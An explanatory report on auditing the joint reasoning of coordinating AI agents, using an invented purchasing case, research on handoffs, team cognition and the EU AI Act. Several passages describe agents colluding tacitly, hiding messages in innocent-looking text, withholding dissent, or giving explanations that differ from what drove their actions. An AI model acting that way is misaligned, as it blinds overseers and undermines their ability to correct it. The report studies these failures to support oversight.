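# Making the Joint Reasoning of Coordinating AI Agents Auditable by Human Overseers

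## Why reading each agent's record is not enough

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, usually over many steps and often by calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Many current agents run on a large language model. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this loop as plan, act, observe, repeat. A multi-agent system contains more than one agent, and each can affect what the others do or know. It may do so through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that several agents read and write.

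An overseer is a person responsible for understanding the agents, judging them and, if necessary, stopping or correcting them. With a single agent, the overseer can read its trace, the recorded sequence of its inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs. With five agents, reading the five traces one after the other often fails to explain the outcome, because the outcome depends on how the agents' decisions fit together. As Reid and colleagues point out, the planning and deliberation behind a decision may be scattered across several agents and the handoffs between them, so that no single trace contains all of it. Joint reasoning is the whole chain of observations, messages, assumptions and decisions, spread across several agents, that produced an outcome.

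### Policies and partial views

An agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to turn its observations into an action or a message. The joint policy is all the agents' policies taken together, including how their choices depend on one another.

Agents in a team rarely see the same things. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard mathematical model of this situation, in which the agents share one reward but each has only a partial view of the world. Since no agent sees the true state, each does best to remember its own history of observations and actions and base its choices on it.

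Nobody can oversee a team of agents by listing everything it might do, because even a very simple team can behave in too many ways. For example, two agents might each have two possible actions and two possible observations, and act for three steps. By Amato's formula, each agent has seven possible observation histories and therefore 2⁷ = 128 possible fixed policies, so the pair has 16,384 joint policies. Adding a fourth step raises that number to over a billion.

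### How people arrange agents

In one common arrangement, used by commercial coding tools, a lead agent splits a task among helpers and assembles their results. The lead agent may see only those results, while the helpers' reasoning stays in separate traces.

A pipeline passes work along in stages. The simplest pipelines are fairly safe. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist and hands over the entire original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Longer pipelines are harder to judge. If each of *n* stages succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole pipeline succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, so five stages at 95% give about 77%. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for automatic checks at handoffs, offers this calculation only as intuition, because real stages are not independent. Later agents build on earlier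 output, which can make an early mistake increasingly coherent. A polished final document is therefore weak evidence that the first stage got its facts right.

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then vote. The agents may not be checking the answer independently, even though they appear to be. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, tested more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

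Finally, agents trained separately by different people may interact, as when a customer's shopping agent deals with a shop's sales agent. The overseer on either side may have only half of the record.

Companies can end up with a multi-agent system without choosing to. In mid-2026 the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted seldom connected agents on purpose outside coding, but agents working for different employees could already encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code. In 2025 a shared file misled agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the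 list existed, and four agents searched for the contents for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was no such list. The trace of an agent that joined the search late would show a reasonable search for a list it had good reason to think existed.

### A purchase from an unlicensed supplier

Suppose a company has three agents buy its supplies. Finder looks for suppliers, Checker confirms that the chosen supplier holds a valid licence, and Buyer places the order. Finder comes across a copy of a supplier's expired licence and passes the details on in a confident note. Checker could look the supplier up in the official licence register, but Finder's note reads like the report of a completed check, so Checker approves the supplier without looking. Buyer then orders from the unlicensed supplier. A flag from Checker would not have stopped the order, because whoever configured Buyer set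 it to proceed even with a flag open.

Each of the three traces looks acceptable on its own. Finder passed on a licence it had found, Checker worked from a note that seemed settled, and Buyer followed its settings. The error lies partly in what the agents assumed about each other. Finder left the checking to Checker, Checker assumed Finder had already done it, and Buyer's settings made sense only if someone else dealt with flags. None of the traces contains a line stating that nobody consulted the register, because no agent was in a position to write one. Dividing responsibility among the agents is harder and has its own methods.

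Experiments have produced each part of this story. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that ordinary handoffs can preserve a claim that somebody authorised an action but drop the fact that nobody had verified the claim, which makes the next agent much more likely to approve something risky. Finder's note fails in this way. Checker's shortcut resembles a problem found in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), which re-examined ten repairs that agents in a live system had announced as complete. The sample is tiny, but 40% of the announcements about code failed the check, and an agent that believes such an announcement may skip its own precautions. Unsupported assumptions are not rare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counted 764 traces in which agents guessed or assumed without adequate evidence, and 300 in which an agent ignored or did not share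 relevant evidence that was available.

Buyer's part is the best measured. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied safety blockers, which are conditions that must hold before an agent may act. They first confirmed that the upstream agent had detected the problem correctly, then varied the handoff. When the handoff deferred ownership of the problem, 76.7% of the blockers were deactivated, meaning that the issue was still written down but only as a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and set aside. When the handoff had gone through several rounds of compression, 97.2% were deactivated. Prompting for an authorisation check cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, so an overseer who looked only at the actions would have judged the system sound, but 95.3% of the blockers in the written record remained deactivated.

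### Two agents that always match

In the purchasing case, the evidence is at least in writing, and an overseer who compares the traces has a fair chance of finding the gap. A second invented case has no such written evidence. Two agents repeatedly choose left or right, and they always choose the same side. Each chooses left half the time, in no discernible order, so either record alone looks like a series of coin tosses.

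If they were choosing independently, each of the four combinations would turn up a quarter of the time and the agents would match on only half their turns. Instead left-left and right-right each turn up half the time and the mixed pairs never do. The individual records are the same in both situations. In Amato's model, where the agents randomise separately, the probability of a joint action **a** given the agents' histories **h** is a product of individual probabilities:

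$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

No product of separate policies yields left-left half the time and right-right the other half. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) calls this shortfall the product-projection gap.

The agents can close it without communicating. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2012) gives the example of a coin flipped before every move where both agents can see it. Each agent acts on the result, which reveals nothing about what the other agent has observed. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that a designer could instead draw the random numbers beforehand and give every agent a copy.

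That paper also calculates how much such a signal helps. In its example, two agents without memory choose between actions A and B and cannot tell which of two states they are in. If each chooses independently at even odds, they lose an average of R/2 per step, where R can be arbitrarily large. With a shared signal that makes both choose A half the time and both choose B the other half, they average zero. If they start in a known state and each can remember whether A or B comes next, they do better still by alternating in step, without a signal.

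Making matching moves can also be the best way for agents to beat an observer. In *A Cordial Sync* (2020), two agents play rock-paper-scissors as a team against an opponent who sees their joint policy before moving. Their best plan is to always make the same move as each other, with rock, paper and scissors equally likely. They cannot do this if each agent randomises separately.

The evidence of what the two agents are doing appears only when their records are combined. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call such information synergistic. Measuring it requires statistics computed on both records at once.

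### Coordination with and without permission

Two robots carrying a table should turn the same way every time, but bidding agents from two rival firms should not raise their prices together every time. The statistics could look the same in both cases. The difference is whether the people responsible for the agents meant them to work together.

When agents are authorised to work as a team, the overseer wants to know whether their cooperation worked and stayed within its purpose, and the designers can require the agents to record it. Agents that coordinate without permission may leave no such record. They may coordinate tacitly, fitting their actions together without exchanging messages, or they may hide messages in innocent-looking text. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can itself create pressure towards hiding.

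Matching behaviour does not prove that agents planned it together. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, distinguishes groups that act jointly, such as a committee, from aggregates whose members act individually, such as a classroom of students. Two bidding agents built on the same language model might raise prices at the same time because they interpret the same news in the same way. An overseer would want to rule that out before alleging collusion.

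### Transparent, interpretable, explained, auditable

People use these words loosely, but a system can have one of the properties and lack the rest. Transparency means that information is available. If the company in the purchasing example stores every message and lets the overseer read it, the system is transparent in that respect. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Ten thousand lines of log may be clear to the engineer who built the system and useless to the purchasing manager.

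An explanation is a communication that gives reasons, and it is faithful only if it reports what actually drove the decision. Asked about the order, Checker might answer that it approved the supplier because the licence was valid. That answer is plausible but misleading, because the licence had lapsed and Checker never looked at it. Checker approved the supplier because Finder's note was confidently worded.

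A system is auditable when it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an overseer to answer stated questions about what happened and why. For example, an overseer can use the licence register's own access log to check whether any agent queried the register before the order went out, regardless of what the agents write about themselves. Woodgate and colleagues treat transparency as what makes auditing possible, but caution that information may still be of no use to the person who has it.

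People who build these systems ask for much the same evidence. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation who had built multi-agent tools. One wanted a continuous view of what each agent was working on and the knowledge behind its decisions, since errors could arise there. Another stressed that the interactions between agents were the key to understanding why something happened, and admitted that developers usually start to care about transparency only after something unexpected happens.

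### The case for teams

Despite these problems, Drexler, writing at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that dividing work among models can make it easier to oversee than giving the whole job to one large model. In a single all-purpose agent, plans may stay internal and opaque. In Drexler's "open agency", some models propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out limited tasks, so a model that makes a plan has to output it in a form the next component can use. People can often read that output too, although Drexler attaches caveats to this step, and they can reject a plan that is badly explained. Very capable models could fill every role, so the argument does not depend on weak ones. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) lists two further advantages, that each agent works from a shorter context and that its owner can audit or replace it separately, but adds that the design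 creates a new class of failure.

The purchasing example partly supports Drexler. If one model had done everything, the shift from "found a licence" to "the licence is valid" might have happened inside the network and left nothing to read. The team left Finder's note, which has a known sender and can be compared with the register by anyone.

The advantage is limited because a single model may also produce reasoning text, which a language model writes before or between its actions. Reid and colleagues rate that text among the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions, but accept that it can differ from the strategy the model acts on. Messages between agents have the same weakness. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) cites several studies in which agents' actions often did not match what they said.

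A handoff contains only what the sender put into it. Checker never stated its trust in Finder's note in a message, and the two matching agents sent no messages at all. Drexler's argument is strongest for plans that agents must spell out to get the work done. It helps an overseer much less with the assumptions agents make about each other, and each additional agent is another one the others can be wrong about.

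## Deciding which questions the overseer must be able to answer

A team of agents can produce far more text than anyone will read, and even a full record leaves some questions open. Making the system auditable therefore starts with listing the questions that somebody will need to answer. The company needs that list before the agents run, because it cannot recover some evidence afterwards. For instance, if the licence register in the purchasing example keeps no access log, nobody can later tell from the register whether Checker consulted it.

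### What developers, users and auditors want to know

People involved with a system ask different questions about it. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 builders, eight in technical roles and five in non-technical ones such as product management and design. All of them used what they had built in their own work. Only one interview question was directly about transparency, but the participants kept returning to the subject and meant at least three things by it.

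For developers, transparency meant seeing the inner workings to find faults. They wanted to know what information an agent had fetched, which tool it had picked and why, and what the agents had sent each other. One participant wanted open code and a package that would let outsiders reproduce the results. Another complained that the agents talked so much they were hard to follow, and asked for a way to jump to the relevant part of a conversation.

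The builders thought transparency for users should mean a short account of what the system is for and evidence that it works. It should also cover what the system cannot do, which product descriptions rarely mention. One participant had tried showing the model's confidence estimate beside each reply and had considered letting people hide replies below a chosen level. Some wanted to display the agents' exchanges as a scrollable group chat, or as a flow diagram if the work followed a fixed process.

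Participants who worked under heavy compliance rules had auditors in mind and wanted to be able to reconstruct how the agents had reached an answer and which data they had used. They also wanted documentation of a model's training data, known biases and licence terms.

In the purchasing example, a developer would ask why Checker skipped the register. The purchasing manager would ask whether the system will reliably catch an expired licence, and an auditor would ask who was responsible for the check and whether the company can prove it. One display is unlikely to serve all three. Naik and colleagues point out that detail meant for developers can overwhelm users, while a summary simple enough for users may leave out what a compliance audit needs.

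The study is a better guide to developers' needs than to those of the other two groups, because it reports what developers believe users and auditors need. A company drawing up its own list of questions should ask its purchasing manager and its auditor directly.

The "Catch-22" in the study's title came from a participant who thought businesses need transparency to rely on these systems for long, but saw little demand for it at the start. Early customers first want to be convinced that the system works. They ask for transparency once they depend on the system, when its builders have already designed it. Naik and colleagues suggest building in a basic level of transparency from the outset and investigating further when something goes wrong. The case for starting early is strong for record-keeping, at least, because a company that waits for its first serious failure before it begins recording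 will have no record of that failure.

### Should the questions be about agents or about their interactions?

Many existing methods of explaining AI give a person reasons for one output from one system. Jeremiah Bohr argues that this is the wrong thing to explain when the outcome comes from coordination between machines. He considers it a category error to apply tools designed around human decision-making to a process spread over many agents. In his view, doing so produces "governance illusions", in which an interface makes people appear to be in control while the agents coordinate beyond anyone's effective control.

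Bohr proposes "coordination transparency" instead, which directs oversight at what happens between agents, preferably while it is happening. It has four parts, and the purchasing company might apply them as follows:

- **Interaction logs.** The company keeps every handoff, including Finder's note and Checker's approval.
- **Live monitoring.** An alert goes out when Checker approves a supplier without having queried the register.
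- **Points of intervention.** Buyer waits for a set time after an approval, so that a person can hold the order.
- **Boundary conditions.** Buyer cannot place an order at all unless the register has returned a valid licence for that supplier.

The example supports much of Bohr's criticism. Even a perfect explanation of Checker's approval would not reveal that Buyer was set to ignore flags. Reid and colleagues make the related point that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. But "category error" is too strong. A faithful explanation of that one approval would show the overseer that Checker relied on the wording of Finder's note, which was half the problem.

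An obvious reply to Bohr is that a person still has to understand the logs. Under Woodgate and colleagues' definition, information makes a system interpretable to the extent that it reduces the observer's uncertainty about the system or improves their predictions of it. A company could test this by showing purchasing managers the log of an order up to Checker's decision and asking them what Buyer will do if the order is flagged. If they guess no better than managers who have not read the log, the log has not made Buyer's behaviour interpretable to them.

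The reply affects Bohr's four parts unequally. Software can enforce a boundary condition without anyone reading anything, but a point of intervention is of little use unless somebody recognises when to intervene. Live monitoring also places heavy demands on people's limited attention. One failure that concerns Reid and colleagues is oversight becoming saturated before humans can step in. Bohr's argument is a good reason to include interactions in the list of questions, but they still have to be explained to someone.

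### Why auditability is several properties

An overseer who asks the right questions can still mistake the answer to one for the answer to another. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) separately measures six properties that people might group under the word "auditability". Liu trained eight small neural networks independently on each of two standard control tasks, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Liu then extracted simple rules from the networks' recorded behaviour.

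| Property | What Liu checked | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the stored record is unaltered and replays exactly | Why the network acted as it did |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed copy restores the record exactly | What the policy is |
| Rule coverage | How often the extracted rules apply in new situations | Whether the policy acts correctly |
| Behavioural agreement | How often two policies choose the same action in fresh states | Whether they share a common core |
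| Composition quality | How well a policy assembled from several rule sets performs, and how it reaches its decisions | Whether it settles conflicts between rules in the best way |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimates of future reward hold up on new data | Whether combining policies by those estimates is valid |

Liu's central result concerns two networks whose rules looked alike. The task was to keep a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Liu divided each of four measurements into four ranges, which gave 256 boxes covering the possible situations. A rule had the form "in this box, push left". It was accepted only if the network was recorded taking that action in that box at least eight times, and if that action made up at least 70% of its recorded actions there.

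Liu compared the rule sets by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of rules found in both sets divided by the number found in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The result is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Two sets of 100 rules that share 72 contain 128 distinct rules in total, so their overlap is 72/128, or about 0.56. The average overlap across all 28 pairs of Liu's networks on this task was also about 0.56.

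Liu then looked more closely at one pair with an overlap of 0.58. The two rule sets agreed in all 77 boxes that both covered. But when Liu ran both networks on 10,000 fresh states, they chose the same action in only 51.4% of them, which is about what random choice between the two possible actions would produce.

Both findings can be true because a rule summarises a whole box, while a network responds to the exact state inside it. Two networks may both usually push left in a box and still differ at many points within it. The choice of states also matters. In 5,000 states from one network's own runs, that network pushed each way about half the time, while the other pushed in one direction in 4,994 of them. Liu suggests this imbalance as one possible explanation but does not rule out that the boxes were too coarse.

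Liu's pair of networks shows that substantial rule overlap does not guarantee behavioural agreement, so an auditor has reason not to accept overlap as proof of agreement. Liu also concludes that overlap carries no information about agreement, but a single pair on a simple task cannot establish that, because the two might still rise together across many pairs.

In another of Liu's experiments, two of these measurements moved in opposite directions in all eight networks. Liu retrained the networks on the pole task while forcing them to follow rules extracted from their own earlier behaviour. The share of test situations the rules covered rose on average from 48% to 76%. Where the rules applied, however, the share of the networks' choices that matched them fell from 89% to 68%. An auditor who received only the coverage figure would have thought the description of the networks had improved.

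Similarly, a record can pass an integrity check and still be dishonest or misleading. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of a record, the checking program rejected the copy at the first step, but it cannot detect whether the original recorder was honest. A tamper-proof log would not have helped with Finder's note either, because it would have preserved the misleading wording exactly. Liu recommends reporting the six results side by side and never averaging them into one score.

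Requiring more auditability can also reduce performance. Liu combined the eight rule sets into a single policy whose every decision could be traced to its source, and it averaged 206 out of a possible 500 points on the pole task. Averaging the eight networks' outputs scored the full 500, but did not show which network's knowledge produced a decision or whether the networks had disagreed.

A log can correctly show that information passed from one language-model agent to another without showing whether it changed what the second agent did. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) counts every time one agent reads an entry that another has written. In one run, an agent read the value 77 that another agent had left, noted that it was incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. To find out whether an entry changes what its reader does, someone has to alter the entry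 and see what happens.

### What the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, the law partly determines which questions the overseer must be able to answer. The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems in listed areas, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are built into products that EU law already regulates.

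Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications to the system. They must also help both the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it after it goes on the market.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

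- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the EU postponed them days beforehand. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* that the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

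The purchasing agents probably fall outside these duties, since choosing suppliers is not one of the listed areas. A team of agents that screened job applicants would normally fall within them. Its provider would still have to decide whether to record messages between agents, because Article 12 refers to events and does not specify such messages. If a misleading handoff could cause an applicant to be wrongly rejected, there is a good case for treating handoffs as events relevant to risk. Article 14 also bears on the dispute over Bohr's proposal, because it requires both a means of stopping the system and people who can understand it.

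### Questions for the purchasing example

"Why did we buy from an unlicensed supplier?" is too broad to check. The company can break it into smaller questions and decide in advance what evidence would settle each one. That evidence should come from outside the agents where possible, such as from the register's log.

The overseer must also be able to determine what each agent knew and when. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for coordinating agents that act for different parties, would attach to every consequential action the information it was based on, so that an auditor could reconstruct this. In the purchasing case, the auditor could tell whether an agent had seen the licence's expiry date and ignored it or had never received it.

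The company also has to consider which evidence it can obtain. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company runs Finder, Checker and Buyer itself, so it can record all three. If a supplier's sales agent had sent the expired licence, the company would need an agreement with the supplier to see that agent's trace. On the open internet, there may be nobody to make such an agreement with.

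The table assumes that the company can also obtain the register's access log.

| Question | Evidence needed | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did any agent consult the register before the order? | The register's access log and the time of the order | Yes, if the log contains an earlier query for this supplier. No, if a complete log contains none. Gaps in the log leave the question open. |
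| What did Checker know when it approved the supplier? | Time-stamped copies of everything Checker had received | A timeline showing whether the licence's expiry date had reached Checker by then |
| Did the wording of Finder's note lead Checker to skip the register? | Repeated reruns of Checker, some with the original note and some with a note saying that nobody has verified the licence | Yes, if Checker consults the register clearly more often after the reworded note. Checker's own explanation is not enough. |
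| Whose job was it to verify the licence? | The instructions given to each agent, in the version used that day, and the company's own allocation of duties | The name of one responsible agent or person, or a finding that the instructions left the job to nobody |
| Would a flag have stopped the order? | Buyer's settings that day and a test order with a flag open | Buyer either holds the test order or places it |
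| Could a person have stopped the order in time? | A list of alerts and their recipients, the time between approval and order, and a test of the stop control | Yes, only if a named person had the information, the authority and enough time |
| Can the company rely on its own log? | An integrity check, plus a comparison with the register's log and the payment records | The log is unaltered and matches the outside records. This does not make the agents' statements in it true. |
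| Has this happened before? | A comparison of past orders with the register's record of which licences were valid on each date | The number of orders placed without a valid licence, out of the number examined |

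## Choosing what to watch, with help from research on human teams

An overseer with a list of questions still has to decide where in the record to look first. Psychologists face a similar problem when they study why some flight crews and surgical teams coordinate well and others don't, even though their members are competent. They use the term "team cognition" for the knowledge and thinking of a team as a whole.

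Researchers who study human teams use the word "team" fairly narrowly. *Theoretical Underpinning of Interactive Team Cognition* (Cooke, Gorman and colleagues) contrasts a typing pool, where everyone does the same job independently, with a nurse, a surgeon and an anaesthetist, whose jobs differ and depend on one another. Finder, Checker and Buyer are a team in this sense. Five copies of a model that answer the same question and then vote are closer to the typing pool, so research on teams applies to them less directly.

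### Three accounts of how a team thinks

In 1990 Cannon-Bowers and Salas observed that expert teams can often coordinate without communicating. With Converse, they attributed this to the members' similar mental pictures of the task and of each other, which let each member predict what the others will do. Psychologists call these pictures shared mental models. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, distinguish how closely the members' pictures match each other from how closely they match a correct one.

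An overseer can check both by asking each agent separately who verifies the licence. If Finder names Checker and Checker names Finder, the overseer has found a gap before any order goes out. If all three agents name Finder but the company gave the job to Checker, they agree but are wrong.

In Wegner's 1987 idea of transactive memory, each team member knows things the others don't, and the team works because everyone knows whom to ask. An overseer who takes this view lists which agent has access to which information, then tests whether the other agents also know who has what. Buyer, for example, should know which agent can explain an open flag.

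Cooke and others hold that a team's thinking takes place in its interactions. *Team Cognition as Interaction* argues that researchers therefore have to measure it at the level of the team, not by adding up what the members know. Gorman and colleagues take a similar view of a team's awareness of its situation. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024), in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, summarise this awareness as sending information to the right member at the right place and time. This account gives priority to one question already on the purchasing company's list: what Checker knew when it approved the supplier.

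Transactive memory and interactive team cognition suggest watching different things, and the purchasing example gives each some support. Even if every agent had known that Checker could consult the register, the order would still have gone wrong, because nothing in the exchange prompted Checker to do so. That favours Cooke's account. But an overseer who reads only the messages sees a confident note followed by a quick approval, which looks like smooth teamwork. To notice that a register query is missing, the overseer has to know that Checker had access to the register. The overseer therefore needs the directory to know which queries to expect, and the messages and access logs to see whether the agents made them.

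### Evidence from human teams

In 2010 DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, covering 3,738 teams. Team cognition accounted for about 14% of the variation in team performance, a correlation of about 0.38. It still added 7 percentage points after they controlled for team cohesion and how members worked together. Transactive memory predicted performance better than shared mental models did.

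That last result did not hold when Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis with 128 studies of 4,943 teams in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (2017). The correlation with performance was 0.39 for knowledge that members share and 0.29 for knowledge that they divide among themselves. Divided knowledge was still more closely related to teamwork behaviour such as planning and coordinating, at 0.44 against 0.32 for shared knowledge. But the 0.44 is an average, and the researchers estimated that 80% of the underlying correlations lay between 0.02 and 0.86. Since the ranking depends on the outcome and on which studies are included, an overseer has no good reason to watch only one kind of knowledge.

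These are also correlations, and *Conditioning team cognition* (2023) notes that they are stronger in field settings and in non-experimental studies. Some of the association may therefore exist because good performance improves shared understanding. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected influence in both directions, since people who work well together come to understand each other. Getting agents to give matching answers about their roles will not necessarily make them perform better.

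Cooke's group has studied interaction more directly, with three-person crews who fly a simulated drone to photograph targets. One person flies, one plans the route and one operates the camera, and each needs information from the others. The researchers disrupt the crew's routine, for example by cutting a voice link during a mission, and watch whether the crew finds another way to pass on the information.

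In one of these experiments, crews that had practised with disruptions did better than other crews in two of three later missions that tested how they adapted to new situations. Crews whose members had learned about each other's jobs did best in the third. Practice at re-coordinating seems to have helped more often than shared knowledge, though both helped. An overseer can use a disruption test to find out whether a team depends on a single route for some vital fact, which a log of successful missions cannot show.

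### Facts that only one member knows

In 1985, Stasser and Titus published the best-known test of how groups pool information. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that every member has favour a wrong choice, but the group can find the right one by combining facts that are each held by one member. People tend to discuss what they all know already. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise later research in which groups repeated common facts more than unique ones and so reinforced their first preference. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups of people revealed an average of 1.7 private facts about the correct candidate without help, and 2.3 when a language model facilitated the discussion.

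*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups of language models on such tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

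Li and colleagues first tried three tasks on people and on GPT-4.1:

| | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct when given all the facts at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 used a complete set of facts better than the people did, but was worse at assembling one. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1%, while a single model with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best group, of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%, versus 98.1% with all the facts. Discussion helped larger groups less, adding about 35 percentage points for three agents and less than one point for seven, although the larger sizes had only five tasks each.

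To find out where the groups were failing, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion each round raised accuracy only to 24.1%, because the summariser could not include facts that nobody had mentioned.

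Two further experiments bear on the disagreement between transactive memory and interactive team cognition. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that they might hold different information produced 36.7% accuracy, compared with 20% to 24% under ordinary cooperative instructions. On the 18 tasks, Li and colleagues didn't tell the agents that their information differed, but changed how they talked. For two rounds, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0%. Changing the interaction seems to have helped far more than awareness alone, which supports Cooke's account. However, the comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed and neither experiment gave the agents a directory of who held which facts.

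Newer models still have the problem. Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 95.4% of the same 65 tasks correctly when given all the facts, but only 43.1% after agents had taken turns speaking. Most of the models in this research are small or mid-sized, so the strongest current ones may do better.

### When agents keep their disagreement to themselves

An agent can also hide its disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, put five agents on a hiring panel. In each round, every agent published a recommendation and could disclose one private note. The researchers also asked each agent for its recommendation in a separate query and told it that nobody on the panel would see the answer. They counted an agent as withholding dissent if its private answer differed from the majority's and it then publicly recommended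 the majority's candidate.

They built a simple model of when a correct minority can win over the rest. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*, and if it does so, it adopts the majority's answer privately as well with probability *a*. When agents voice their views, seeing disagreement leads some of them to reconsider, which moves answers towards the correct one at a net rate γ. A small correct minority grows only if open correction outweighs silent conversion:

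$$(1-c)\,\gamma > c\,a \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad c < c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}$$

If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the threshold *c\** is about 0.55. Discussion can then correct a team that starts out almost entirely wrong only if its agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

In tests on nine models, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above their own threshold. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks and was unclear on the third. Instructions had a large effect on withholding. Agents withheld less when asked to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, and more when told that the team valued agreement.

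Models that reason at length before answering withheld less, but they shared mainly the evidence that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, disclosed more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. An overseer should therefore not take open disagreement as a sign that the agents have shared the relevant facts.

If an agent regularly recommends one supplier in private and another in front of other agents, its public agreement is poor evidence that the choice is sound. This holds whether or not the private answers are what the model believes, and Mansuri and colleagues do not claim that they are.

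### Working out a team's state from its routine messages

Questioning every agent all the time takes a lot of resources, and a company may not be able to modify agents that someone else built. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a way to follow a team using only the messages it sends as it works. The team had 11 to 20 software agents, including simulated helicopter pilots and a route planner, and carried out a simulated evacuation. In a 15-minute run, regular status reports from 11 agents would have taken about 50,000 messages, while the agents normally exchanged about 100.

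The monitoring program started with the team's written plan, which listed the steps and who carried out each one. If a transport helicopter announced that it was starting its part of the landing manoeuvre, the program inferred that the escort helicopters had started theirs, because the plan had both groups start together. Between messages, it estimated the team's progress from the typical length of each step. It also learned at which steps the agents usually sent a message, so it took the absence of a message as evidence that the team had not reached that step.

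Kaminka and colleagues compared the program's best guess with the team's true state at 22 to 45 points in each of ten runs. When the program tracked each agent separately, it was right less than 4% of the time. When it used knowledge of how the team worked together, its accuracy averaged 84% and ranged from 72% to 97%. Five novices who received the same messages and plans averaged no more than 70% even on their best run. One expert, the paper's first author, did about as well as the program. When the researchers hid a random 10% of messages from the program in three of the runs, its accuracy fell by less than 8% in two and by slightly more than 10% in the third.

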